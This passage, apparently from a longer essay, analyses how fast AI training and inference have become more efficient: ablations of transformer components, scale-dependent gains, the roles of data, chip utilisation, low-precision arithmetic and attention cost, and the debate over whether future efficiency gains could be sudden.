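Hernandez and Brown also looked at how much computation image models need to run once trained. Five years after AlexNet, a new model matched its performance with 18 times fewer operations per image. The number of operations needed therefore fell by a factor of about 1.8 per year, almost the same rate as for training.

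Outsiders can usually see only the prices of language models, and these have fallen much faster. Scher calculated how quickly the lowest price per token fell at each capability level. The median was a fall by a factor of 37 a year, with a range from 3 to nearly 1,000. He also quotes Epoch AI's figures of 9, 40 and 900 for three capability levels, and OpenAI's figure of 40.

These prices are poor measures of software progress for three reasons. First, they also fall when hardware gets cheaper. Second, they include profit margins, so a company can cut its price to win customers, or because a competitor has appeared, without any change in its costs. Third, the price per token doesn't reflect the length of the answers. If it falls 40-fold but a new model uses eight times as many tokens, the price per answer falls only fivefold. The newer of the two Qwen models costs about the same per token as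 the older one but writes so much more that it is more expensive to use, even though it took a tenth of the compute to train.

The price of training a model can fall much faster than the number of operations required. In one contest, entrants had to train an image model to a set accuracy as cheaply as possible, and in under a year the lowest cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years. Cheaper cloud computing, better chips and fuller use of those chips also helped lower the cost.

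Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, made the most careful correction for language models. They measured the price of completing a whole benchmark, which accounts for longer answers, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To reduce the effect of profit margins, they then looked only at open models, which any company can download and offer, so competition should keep prices near costs. After they also divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year.

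*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that this matches both the threefold yearly gain in training and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The match is weaker support than it seems, because the corrected price includes savings from better code such as FlashAttention, which training compute leaves out.

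## What the AI gains were made of

The yearly rates of progress don't show whether AI's gains came from one large change of method or from many small ones. To find out, researchers have to retrain models with and without particular changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that the switch to the transformer probably improved efficiency more than all the other changes they studied combined. Its benefit also seems to grow with training compute, so a single invention from 2017 could have produced what looked like years of steady progress.

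### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss, which is its error in predicting the next token.

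| Newer component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the size of each parameter's changes separately | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes a simple function between two multiplications | 1.17 |
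| RMSNorm | Simplifies the normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the changes gradually during training | Under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Apart from the optimiser (AdamW), the components in the table should together make the model 3.55 times more efficient, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed them all at once, efficiency changed by a factor of only 1.33. Over the whole path from the older LSTM design to the modern transformer, the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement if they multiplied, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

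Their explanation is that the parts of a model suit one another. An old component can do worse inside a modern model than it did in its original design, so replacing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed. The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted through many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. Both methods give less than multiplication predicts.

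Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test three improvements well at this size, so they took estimates from other papers: about 2x for mixture-of-experts, 3x for better data and 1.6x for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total gain to about 76x. The fitted trend in *Algorithmic progress in language models* implied a gain of 22,000x over roughly the same period, about 290 times as large.

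### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from improvements that help large training runs more than small ones. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already distinguished compute-dependent from compute-independent advances. Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A transformer uses attention to access every earlier token directly, and in training it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

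Some of any text is unpredictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an estimate of this minimum, 1.9, from every loss and plotted the remainder, the excess loss, against training compute. On logarithmic axes, each design's best results lie close to a straight line, and the transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the better score of 2.5.

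A little algebra shows why the gain grows. Suppose the old method's excess loss is a·C^(−p) when it uses compute C, and the new method's is b·C^(−q), with q larger than p. If the new method needs only compute C′ to match the old one, then

a·C^(−p) = b·C′^(−q)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If p is 0.07 and q is 0.09, the exponent is 2/9, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 10^(2/9), or about 1.7.

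The FFT cuts the number of steps from n² to n log n, a gain that grows much faster. The table compares the two, starting from a list of 1,000 readings for the FFT.

| Increase in compute or list length | Growth in the AI gain (p = 0.07, q = 0.09) | Growth in the FFT's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.6 times | 500 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 22 times | 330,000 times |

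With these exponents, compute has to rise about 30,000-fold before the gain rises tenfold. AI developers have increased compute by more than that, so even this slow growth produces a large increase in the gain.

The two fitted lines would also cross if extended to smaller runs, at around 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would be the better choice. This is an extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP and above. But it shows how a researcher with too little compute could test a valuable new design and reject it.

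The gain from later components varied less with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a "retro" one that lacked the newer activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM, and they treated the gain from these components as constant. This is an approximation, because even the small difference between the two transformers would roughly double the gain if the trends continued to 2023 compute budgets.

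### From small models to 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023. Here they measured the gain at the transformer's compute instead of the LSTM's, which changes the exponent to q/p − 1. On these lines, the gain slightly more than doubles with each tenfold rise in compute.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
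|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 |

Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. Developers with large budgets therefore gained far more from the same inventions than developers with small budgets.

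Rebalancing means changing how training compute is divided between model size and the amount of training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the same amount can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a model trained with ten times the compute would be 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Their rule, named after a model called Chinchilla, works out to around 20 tokens per parameter.

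For the 2023 budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla rule is a factor of only 1.2 for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 for the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan and colleagues had worked with small models, where the mistake made little difference and was hard to see. They had also left some parameters out of their count.

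The 3.7 figure is the calculated saving for a developer who had been following the Kaplan rule. It isn't known how many developers followed it, so the historical saving may have been smaller. The saving also comes from correcting an error, so developers can get it only once.

The last factor, 2.6, combines the newer transformer components with mixture-of-experts, a design that divides part of the model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that report larger gains, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰. The papers disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute, so 2.6 is too low if they are right.

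Essays often quote larger totals because an earlier version of the paper extended the lines to 2025 compute. That version, summarised in MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gave a total of about 21,400. The 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain is 6.5 times the revised total of 3,360. They suggest that data selection, better tokenisers, smaller innovations or errors in their exponents could account for the difference.

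### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 budget is about 100,000 times larger than the largest runs in the experiment, so a small error in the slopes becomes a large error in the total. If the true difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed at their measured positions at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The lines may also bend in the untested range.

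Other estimates of the transformer's gain are also consistent with a large one. Gundlach and colleagues' lines give a factor of 77 at 2017 compute budgets, and they cite a separate estimate of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a median of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, although Gundlach and colleagues quote a figure of 60 from the same study. Few of the models behind the 7.2 estimate used the older designs with much compute.

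A weak LSTM would also make the transformer look better than it is. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that an LSTM with one layer did better than one with two, but they concede that a more thorough search might find settings that let LSTMs scale better. According to the published settings, the LSTM was trained on sequences of 32 tokens and the transformer on sequences of 128, which may also have put the LSTM at a disadvantage.

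Later recurrent networks, which read text in order as LSTMs do, are much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, with standard transformers in 672 training runs, on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss at every amount of training compute tested, up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. This is partly because the compute it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows faster, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model.

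Beck and colleagues developed the xLSTM themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing. Their result is consistent with the factor of 352, which compares the transformer with the kind of LSTM that developers had in 2012. But it suggests that attention isn't the only way to make models improve faster as compute grows. Without the transformer, researchers might have got much of the same gain by improving the LSTM, though probably later and in smaller steps.

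### One set of models, two rates of progress

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year on a steadily larger compute budget. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the gain stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

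The developer hasn't improved the design. Similarly, Kadane's method beats brute force by a wider margin on longer lists, so anyone who tracked that margin as computers took them on would record rapid progress, even though the algorithm hadn't changed since the 1970s.

This may explain some of the fast yearly rates for AI. The formulas behind them mostly assume that better software gives the same gain at every scale, and Ho and colleagues say they assumed this because they lacked the data to test it. Developers increased compute about fourfold a year over the same period, so a benefit from the transformer that grew with compute would look like a stream of new inventions. According to Forethought, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP in the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures reduces the gain between 2017 and 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold, and the transformer still accounts for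 nearly all of the smaller gain.

### Better algorithms or better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments can't measure how much improvements in data contributed. They note that recent datasets may matter more than older ones did and cite an experiment that Patel and Han published in September 2026.

Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe (the model's design, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to pick out useful pages. Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also trained models at five compute budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOP,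 training each model at least three times to reduce the effect of chance.

Loss is a poor measure for comparing datasets, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7.

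Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with the 2025 recipe and data, and found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times. Multiplying the separate gains from recipes (3.7) and data (12) gives 44, so, as in the ablations, the separate gains combine to more than the measured total. Crediting data with its full 12 leaves a factor of only about 1.25 for recipes, while crediting recipes with their full 3.7 leaves about 4 for data. Data's contribution is larger either way, but only slightly in the second case.

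The results also depend on their choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES mostly tests English prose. Patel and Han say that coding or problem-solving tests would give very different numbers. They also note that they tuned few settings besides the learning rate, that another choice of recipe or dataset for a given year could change the result, and that they didn't test synthetic data (text written by AI models) or post-training.

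*Physics of Language Models* (2026), which reports on 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, questions whether standard benchmark scores detect the important differences between architectures. If they don't, benchmark comparisons will understate the gains from better recipes.

The two studies can both be right, because they varied different things.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
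|---|---|---|
| Varied | Architecture and its components | Yearly recipes and datasets |
| Kept the same | Dataset | Basic transformer design |
| Measure | Loss | Ten benchmarks |
| Largest runs | About 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Largest contribution | Transformer, 352 at 2023 compute | Data, 12.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, is already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the largest step in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Patel and Han also searched for the best balance of model size and training text for every combination, which removes the gain from the Chinchilla rule. Both studies found that, apart from these two changes, improvements to the model contributed little at small scale.

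Neither study can show whether data still matters more in the largest training runs. Patel and Han suspect that it matters less there, because large models, unlike small ones, have plenty of capacity to waste on bad text. They also think their measure undervalues better recipes, which may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the first of these ideas. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens of web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the sample. Small models learned more from filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best when trained on the unfiltered sample, after many passes through it. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped models that were large enough and trained for long enough.

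The benefit of filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows, while the transformer's benefit grows. But it may not disappear soon. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Filtering also seems to help at budgets well above Patel and Han's. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the makers of DCLM, a heavily filtered dataset, claimed a tenfold gain for it in a study with runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Most older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another.

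The case for data first came from practitioners' experience. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argued that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, mainly because of its training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while much of Qwen3's data was synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, which is close to what Patel and Han later did.

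*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar view from a single case. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a recent program, nanochat, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a 600-fold drop. The post suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, the learning algorithm 5, better-fitted code 2.5 and data 8. These factors multiply to the right total, but they are guesses, and nobody has measured them separately.

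Anson Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, takes both data and scale-dependent algorithms seriously as explanations for the gains. He thinks data better explains the most recent progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains need in order to increase.

On present evidence, the transformer was the only clear step change in how developers train language models, and better data was probably the largest improvement in the years after. The transformer predicts ordinary text better for the same compute, but some of the gain from data comes from choosing training text that resembles the test. Millidge points out that Llama 2 probably retains more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark measures.

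Training compute also leaves out much of the cost of better data, such as the large sums developers pay experts to write questions and worked answers. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's output, and the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, a more than 30-fold gain available only to someone who already has BERT.

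## How much room is left for cheaper AI

Some of the remaining savings in AI training have calculable limits. For example, if a run's chips do useful arithmetic at a fifth of their peak rate, keeping them busier can make the run at most five times cheaper. Other savings, such as those from learning from far less text, have no known limit, and the largest claims are about these.

### Keeping the chips busy

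Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the training of Beam, an open language model. The company trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens using 6,144 Nvidia chips for 21.9 days. When running steadily, the chips did useful arithmetic at 21% of their peak rate for 16-bit numbers. The average was 18%, because the run restarted 103 times and typically took 50 minutes each time to get back to 95% of full speed. Steps that count towards the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days, and the rest went to failures, lost progress and other uses of the cluster.

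The size of the model provides a check on these figures. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. At their peak rate, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in the same time. The run therefore used about 13% of their capacity, close to the 14% from multiplying 18% by 77%. Perfect use of the chips would have made the run seven to eight times cheaper.

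No large run gets near that, because chips that share a model spend time waiting for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that exchanging parameters takes 10–15% of the time with 64 chips, and recommends aiming for utilisation above 40%. Engineers installed fixes for the last fifth of Beam's training steps that raised the productive share of time from 73% to 92%. The run would have been about 2.7 times cheaper with 40% utilisation and 92% productive time throughout.

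Utilisation was lower in later stages of training, at 13.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. But Reflection AI leaves attention's own arithmetic out of its count, an omission that matters much more for long texts than for short ones, so actual utilisation was probably higher than 7.7%. The figures also don't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. That stage used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, more than twice the chip time of pre-training.

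### Fewer bits and fewer parameters

Beam's developers mostly used 16-bit numbers. Four-bit numbers take up a quarter of the memory, and halving the number of bits generally doubles a chip's peak speed, so the nominal gain from switching is fourfold. A number needs at least one bit, so using even fewer bits could add at most another factor of four.

Training works surprisingly well with less precise numbers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model trained on 20 trillion tokens with 4-bit arithmetic in most of its layers. At three points, the developers made a copy, switched it to 16-bit numbers and continued training. On average, the copies' loss was less than 0.4% lower than the 4-bit model's. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports gaps of up to 1% for smaller models, so the gap seems to shrink as models get larger.

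Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute to close. On the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for modern transformers, reducing the excess loss by 1% takes about 11% more compute. But a small difference in loss may not matter to users. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching from 4-bit to 8-bit numbers late in training lowered the loss but did not lead to a sustained improvement on benchmarks.

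The measured speed-up is much smaller than the nominal one. In *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), 4-bit arithmetic made training a four-billion-parameter model only about 20% faster. By Amdahl's law, making arithmetic four times faster in a part of the program that took 22% of the time would have the same effect. Larger models probably gain more, because multiplying large matrices takes up a larger share of their training time.

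| Source of saving | Starting point | Most it could give | Achieved or recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher utilisation | 18% of 16-bit peak | 5.6 times | 2.2 times (at 40%) |
| Less lost time | 77% productive | 1.3 times | 1.2 times (at 92%) |
| 4-bit numbers | 16-bit numbers | 4 times (nominal) | 1.2 times |
| All three | | 29 times | 3.2 times |

Multiplying the rows slightly overstates the room left. Developers often measure low-precision runs against the 16-bit peak, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does for 8-bit runs, so part of a rise in utilisation may come from using fewer bits. None of the three reduces the number of operations, so none counts as a compute-equivalent gain.

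Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of operations by using only some of their parameters for each token. Beam uses 4.7% of its 501 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 10% of its 550 billion. If Beam were as good as an ordinary model that used all 501 billion for each token, the reduction would be 21-fold. That is an upper limit, and Beam already benefits from whatever the true reduction is.

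It isn't clear how much more computation models can save by using fewer of their small networks for each token. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 22 of the 512 in a layer. Using only one would cut that part of the arithmetic 22-fold, but the model would probably be worse, and it would still need enough memory for all 550 billion parameters.

Moving data between the small networks also takes time. In tests in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), spreading the networks over more chips helped within a closely linked group of eight chips but hurt beyond it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) cites measurements by Meta in which each chip did 160 trillion operations a second on an ordinary model and 115 trillion on a sparse one. At those rates, a sparse model that needed half the operations would train only about 1.4 times as fast.

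### Attention and the length of the text

Attention looks like a good candidate for a step change, because its cost grows with the square of the text's length. How much a better method would save depends on that length. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for the operations needed to train an eight-billion-parameter model on one token:

6 × 7.5 billion + 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × S

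The first part, 45 billion operations, covers the parameters, except those that only look up tokens. The second part covers attention, where S is the length of the text in tokens. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 sets of queries and keys, and each query or key is a list of 128 numbers. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 8,192 tokens, and the other rows below use the same formula.

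| Length of text (tokens) | Attention per token (billions of operations) | Share of total | Gain if attention were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 3% | 1.04 times |
| 8,192 | 12.9 | 22% | 1.3 times |
| 131,072 | 206 | 82% | 5.6 times |
| 1,048,576 | 1,649 | 97% | 38 times |

In a language model, each token only uses the tokens before it. A program that skips the later tokens halves the work of attention, which lowers attention's share of the computation to 13% at 8,192 tokens and 95% at a million. In Beam's pre-training, where tokens only attended to others in the same document, the share was about 2%. A perfect replacement for attention would have saved almost no computation there, but it could cut the computation for very long texts to a small fraction.

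Alman and Song showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that whether a faster method can closely approximate attention depends on the size of the numbers in the queries and keys. Suppose a text has n tokens, each query and key is a list of about log n numbers, and none of these numbers is larger than B. If B grows more slowly than √(log n), a program can approximate attention extremely closely in almost linear time. The weights are then fairly even, and a short polynomial can replace the exponential in softmax, so the program can keep a few running totals instead of making n² comparisons.

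If B grows as fast as √(log n), a token can put most of its weight on its closest match. Computing attention then means finding close pairs among n² candidates. Alman and Song proved that if SETH, the conjecture behind the edit-distance bound, is true, no method can come extremely close to the right answer on every input in time that grows like n^1.9, or any other power of n below 2.

That left room for fast methods with modest accuracy. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) ruled these out under the same assumption in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. If all the values lie between 0 and 1, always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½. They proved that no method substantially faster than n² can guarantee a smaller error for every input.

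The new SAT algorithms refuted SETH a month later, so neither result now proves that fast attention is impossible. As with edit distance, there is still some evidence that it is hard to achieve, because a fast attention program would also find approximately closest pairs much faster than any known method.

Even if SETH is true, the bounds apply only to the worst possible inputs. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022), which contains an earlier bound of this kind, leaves the question open for typical inputs. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues found in *Support Basis* that the numbers in real models are rarely small enough for Alman and Song's fast method. Real text may have other structure that algorithms could exploit, as SAT solvers exploit the structure of real chip designs.

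The bounds also apply only to computing softmax attention, whereas users want a model that predicts text well. Developers can replace softmax with a polynomial, which takes linear time, or train a model without attention from the start. One such model, the xLSTM, beat transformers in its developers' tests. Nemotron 3 Ultra combines some attention layers with Mamba layers, which summarise earlier text in a fixed-size memory.

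NVIDIA reports that this hybrid has similar accuracy to three other open models and generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times faster when reading 8,000 tokens and writing 64,000. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA ran its model on different software from the others, and the models differ in more than their attention.

Sparse attention is another approach, in which each new token attends only to a small selection of earlier ones. According to Haverbeck and colleagues, these systems commonly save computation only while writing the answer, and the computation needed to read the initial text still grows with the square of its length.

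### Learning from less text

The largest claimed gap is between the amounts of text that models and people learn from. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or around 200 million by adulthood, and compares this with tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens for a leading AI model. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens are about 120,000 times the human figure.

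One objection is that people start with the results of evolution, while a model starts with random parameters. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to contain a trained brain. Its three billion base pairs hold about 750 megabytes at two bits each, compared with terabytes for a leading model. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method and useful drives, such as curiosity. Developers would have to find their own versions, but the cost of doing so is separate from the cost of using them.

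People also learn from their other senses. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much information a child's eyes send to the brain by the age of 12. About a million nerve fibres per eye each carry ten bits a second. With a small allowance for the second eye, that makes 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 200 million waking seconds. Forty trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure the child receives 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

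Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, though, and people born blind are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in a reply to the post, as does Patel in his essay. Sight may help a child learn what words mean, but it can't be essential to learning from little text.

A third explanation is the brain's size. It has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel puts leading models at about five trillion parameters. Larger models need less text, but only up to a point. In the formula error = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, the two terms are about equal when a developer has balanced model size and text well. An infinitely large model would remove the first term, so the second could double without raising the error, and the text could shrink by a factor of 2^(1/b). With b at 0.37, the value from controlled experiments, that factor is 6.5.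 Patel gets about ten from the Chinchilla paper's constants, and both figures are far below 120,000.

Models also learn a much wider range of subjects than any one person does. If it took 1,000 specialists to match that range, and none of their reading overlapped, they would have taken in 200 billion words in total. Beam's training text would still be about 120 times larger. Patel adds that trained models still need far more examples than people do, and that hundreds of experts write demonstrations for each new skill.

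Even so, the gap isn't urgent for developers, because they spread the cost of training over billions of conversations, so even very inefficient learning can be profitable. They have also had plenty of text, so they have had little reason to use less. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites a finding that four passes through the same text work almost as well as one pass through four times as much. Repeating text this way cuts the amount needed to a quarter but saves no computation, because the model processes just as many tokens.

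Other methods use extra computation to save data. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program, scored above the human baseline on average across 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play. It did this by building a model of each game, using the model to plan moves, and repeatedly reanalysing past moves.

Some methods save both, but the measured savings are modest. In one experiment, language models learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster if they first trained on artificial grid patterns. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites human learning as proof that much better learning methods are possible, but concedes that it's unclear how far language models have improved on this measure.

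### The computation in an upbringing

A person may learn from 120,000 times fewer words than Beam without using fewer operations, because the brain can do far more computation per word. Estimates of the brain's total computation are very uncertain. Byrnes guesses that "one consumer gaming GPU" would be enough to train a system with human-level ability from scratch. If such a GPU does 10¹⁴ operations a second, 18 years of learning would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of Beam's pre-training. Even at that total, the brain would do about 2,000 times more computation per word than Beam's training did.

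*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disagrees with Byrnes and puts the requirement at no less than 1,000 times what the best consumer GPU could provide. By the same calculation, that is at least 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17 times Beam's pre-training. Counting synapses doesn't settle the matter. With 150 trillion synapses, an upbringing takes about 9 × 10²² FLOP if each does the equivalent of one operation a second, and 9 × 10²⁴ if each does 100. The human example is therefore good evidence that learning from much less text is possible, but it doesn't show that training could take much less computation.

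A lower bound on the computation needed for intelligence would help to show how much could still be saved, but nobody has a useful one. Unlike sorting, answering questions well has no exact definition. A fixed test can be defined exactly, but a program can pass it by memorising the answers. The answers to 1,000 four-option questions fit into 250 bytes, and looking them up takes hardly any computation. Researchers could show that a model needs at least enough memory for the facts it knows, but that would be little help in working out how many operations it takes to learn them.

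Without a lower bound on the computation AI needs, we can't rule out a thousandfold saving, but we don't know whether anyone could find one. In matrix multiplication, for example, a wide gap between known algorithms and the lower bound has led to little practical improvement. The brain's method might also run poorly on GPUs, because it evolved for slow, noisy cells that store and process information in the same place.

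The table below applies the six conditions to AI. Neglect is the hardest to judge. Developers have worked intensively on reducing training compute, and many still use the Adam family of optimisers after more than a decade of attempts to replace it. They have had much less reason to reduce the amount of text used in training.

| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Unknown for computation, likely for data | Models train on about 100,000 times more words than a person encounters | People show that better learning methods exist |
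| Large problems | Yes | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pre-train Beam | |
| Useful structure | Partly | Sparse models use 5–10% of their parameters per token | Real text may allow much cheaper attention |
| Tolerates error | Yes | 4-bit training raises loss by under 0.4% in a large model | |
| Hardware and data | Partly | Communication between chips reduces the gain from sparse models | A brain-like method may suit GPUs badly |
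| Neglect or weak baseline | No for computation, partly for data | Beam averaged 18% utilisation | Cheap, plentiful text left little reason to use less |

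## Whether the next gain could be sudden, and what automated research changes

If AI training can become a thousand times more efficient, the improvement could come in one step or through many small gains over several years. People who study AI have disagreed about which is more likely since before today's language models existed. A newer argument is that if AI systems did the research, even small gains could add up to a thousandfold improvement within months.

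### The dispute over sudden gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that gains in AI could be sudden. He expected an AI that could improve its own design to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement helps it find the next. According to Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he drew on evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and thought the explosion could take anywhere from seconds to years.

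In *Foom and Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects the jump to come from a new kind of AI that learns in a more brain-like way. He thinks very little research will separate the first unimpressive versions from systems far more capable than people. This fits his guess that one gaming GPU could train a system with human-level ability.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects smoother progress. In his 2021 post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* he offered up to $10,000 for a careful measurement of how chess programs had improved. One reader objected that chess was a biased choice because its progress had been slow and steady, while on some other problems a single paper had cut the computation by 20 orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases on problems anyone cared about, because researchers had found those breakthroughs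 before the problems mattered.

The fast Fourier transform is the best example of a sudden gain, because when it spread after 1965, Janine Connes already had records on which it was over 10,000 times faster than the direct method. But Gauss had the idea long before, when it saved little work. A much better way to train AI could likewise already exist in an old paper, from a time when it could be tested only on small models.

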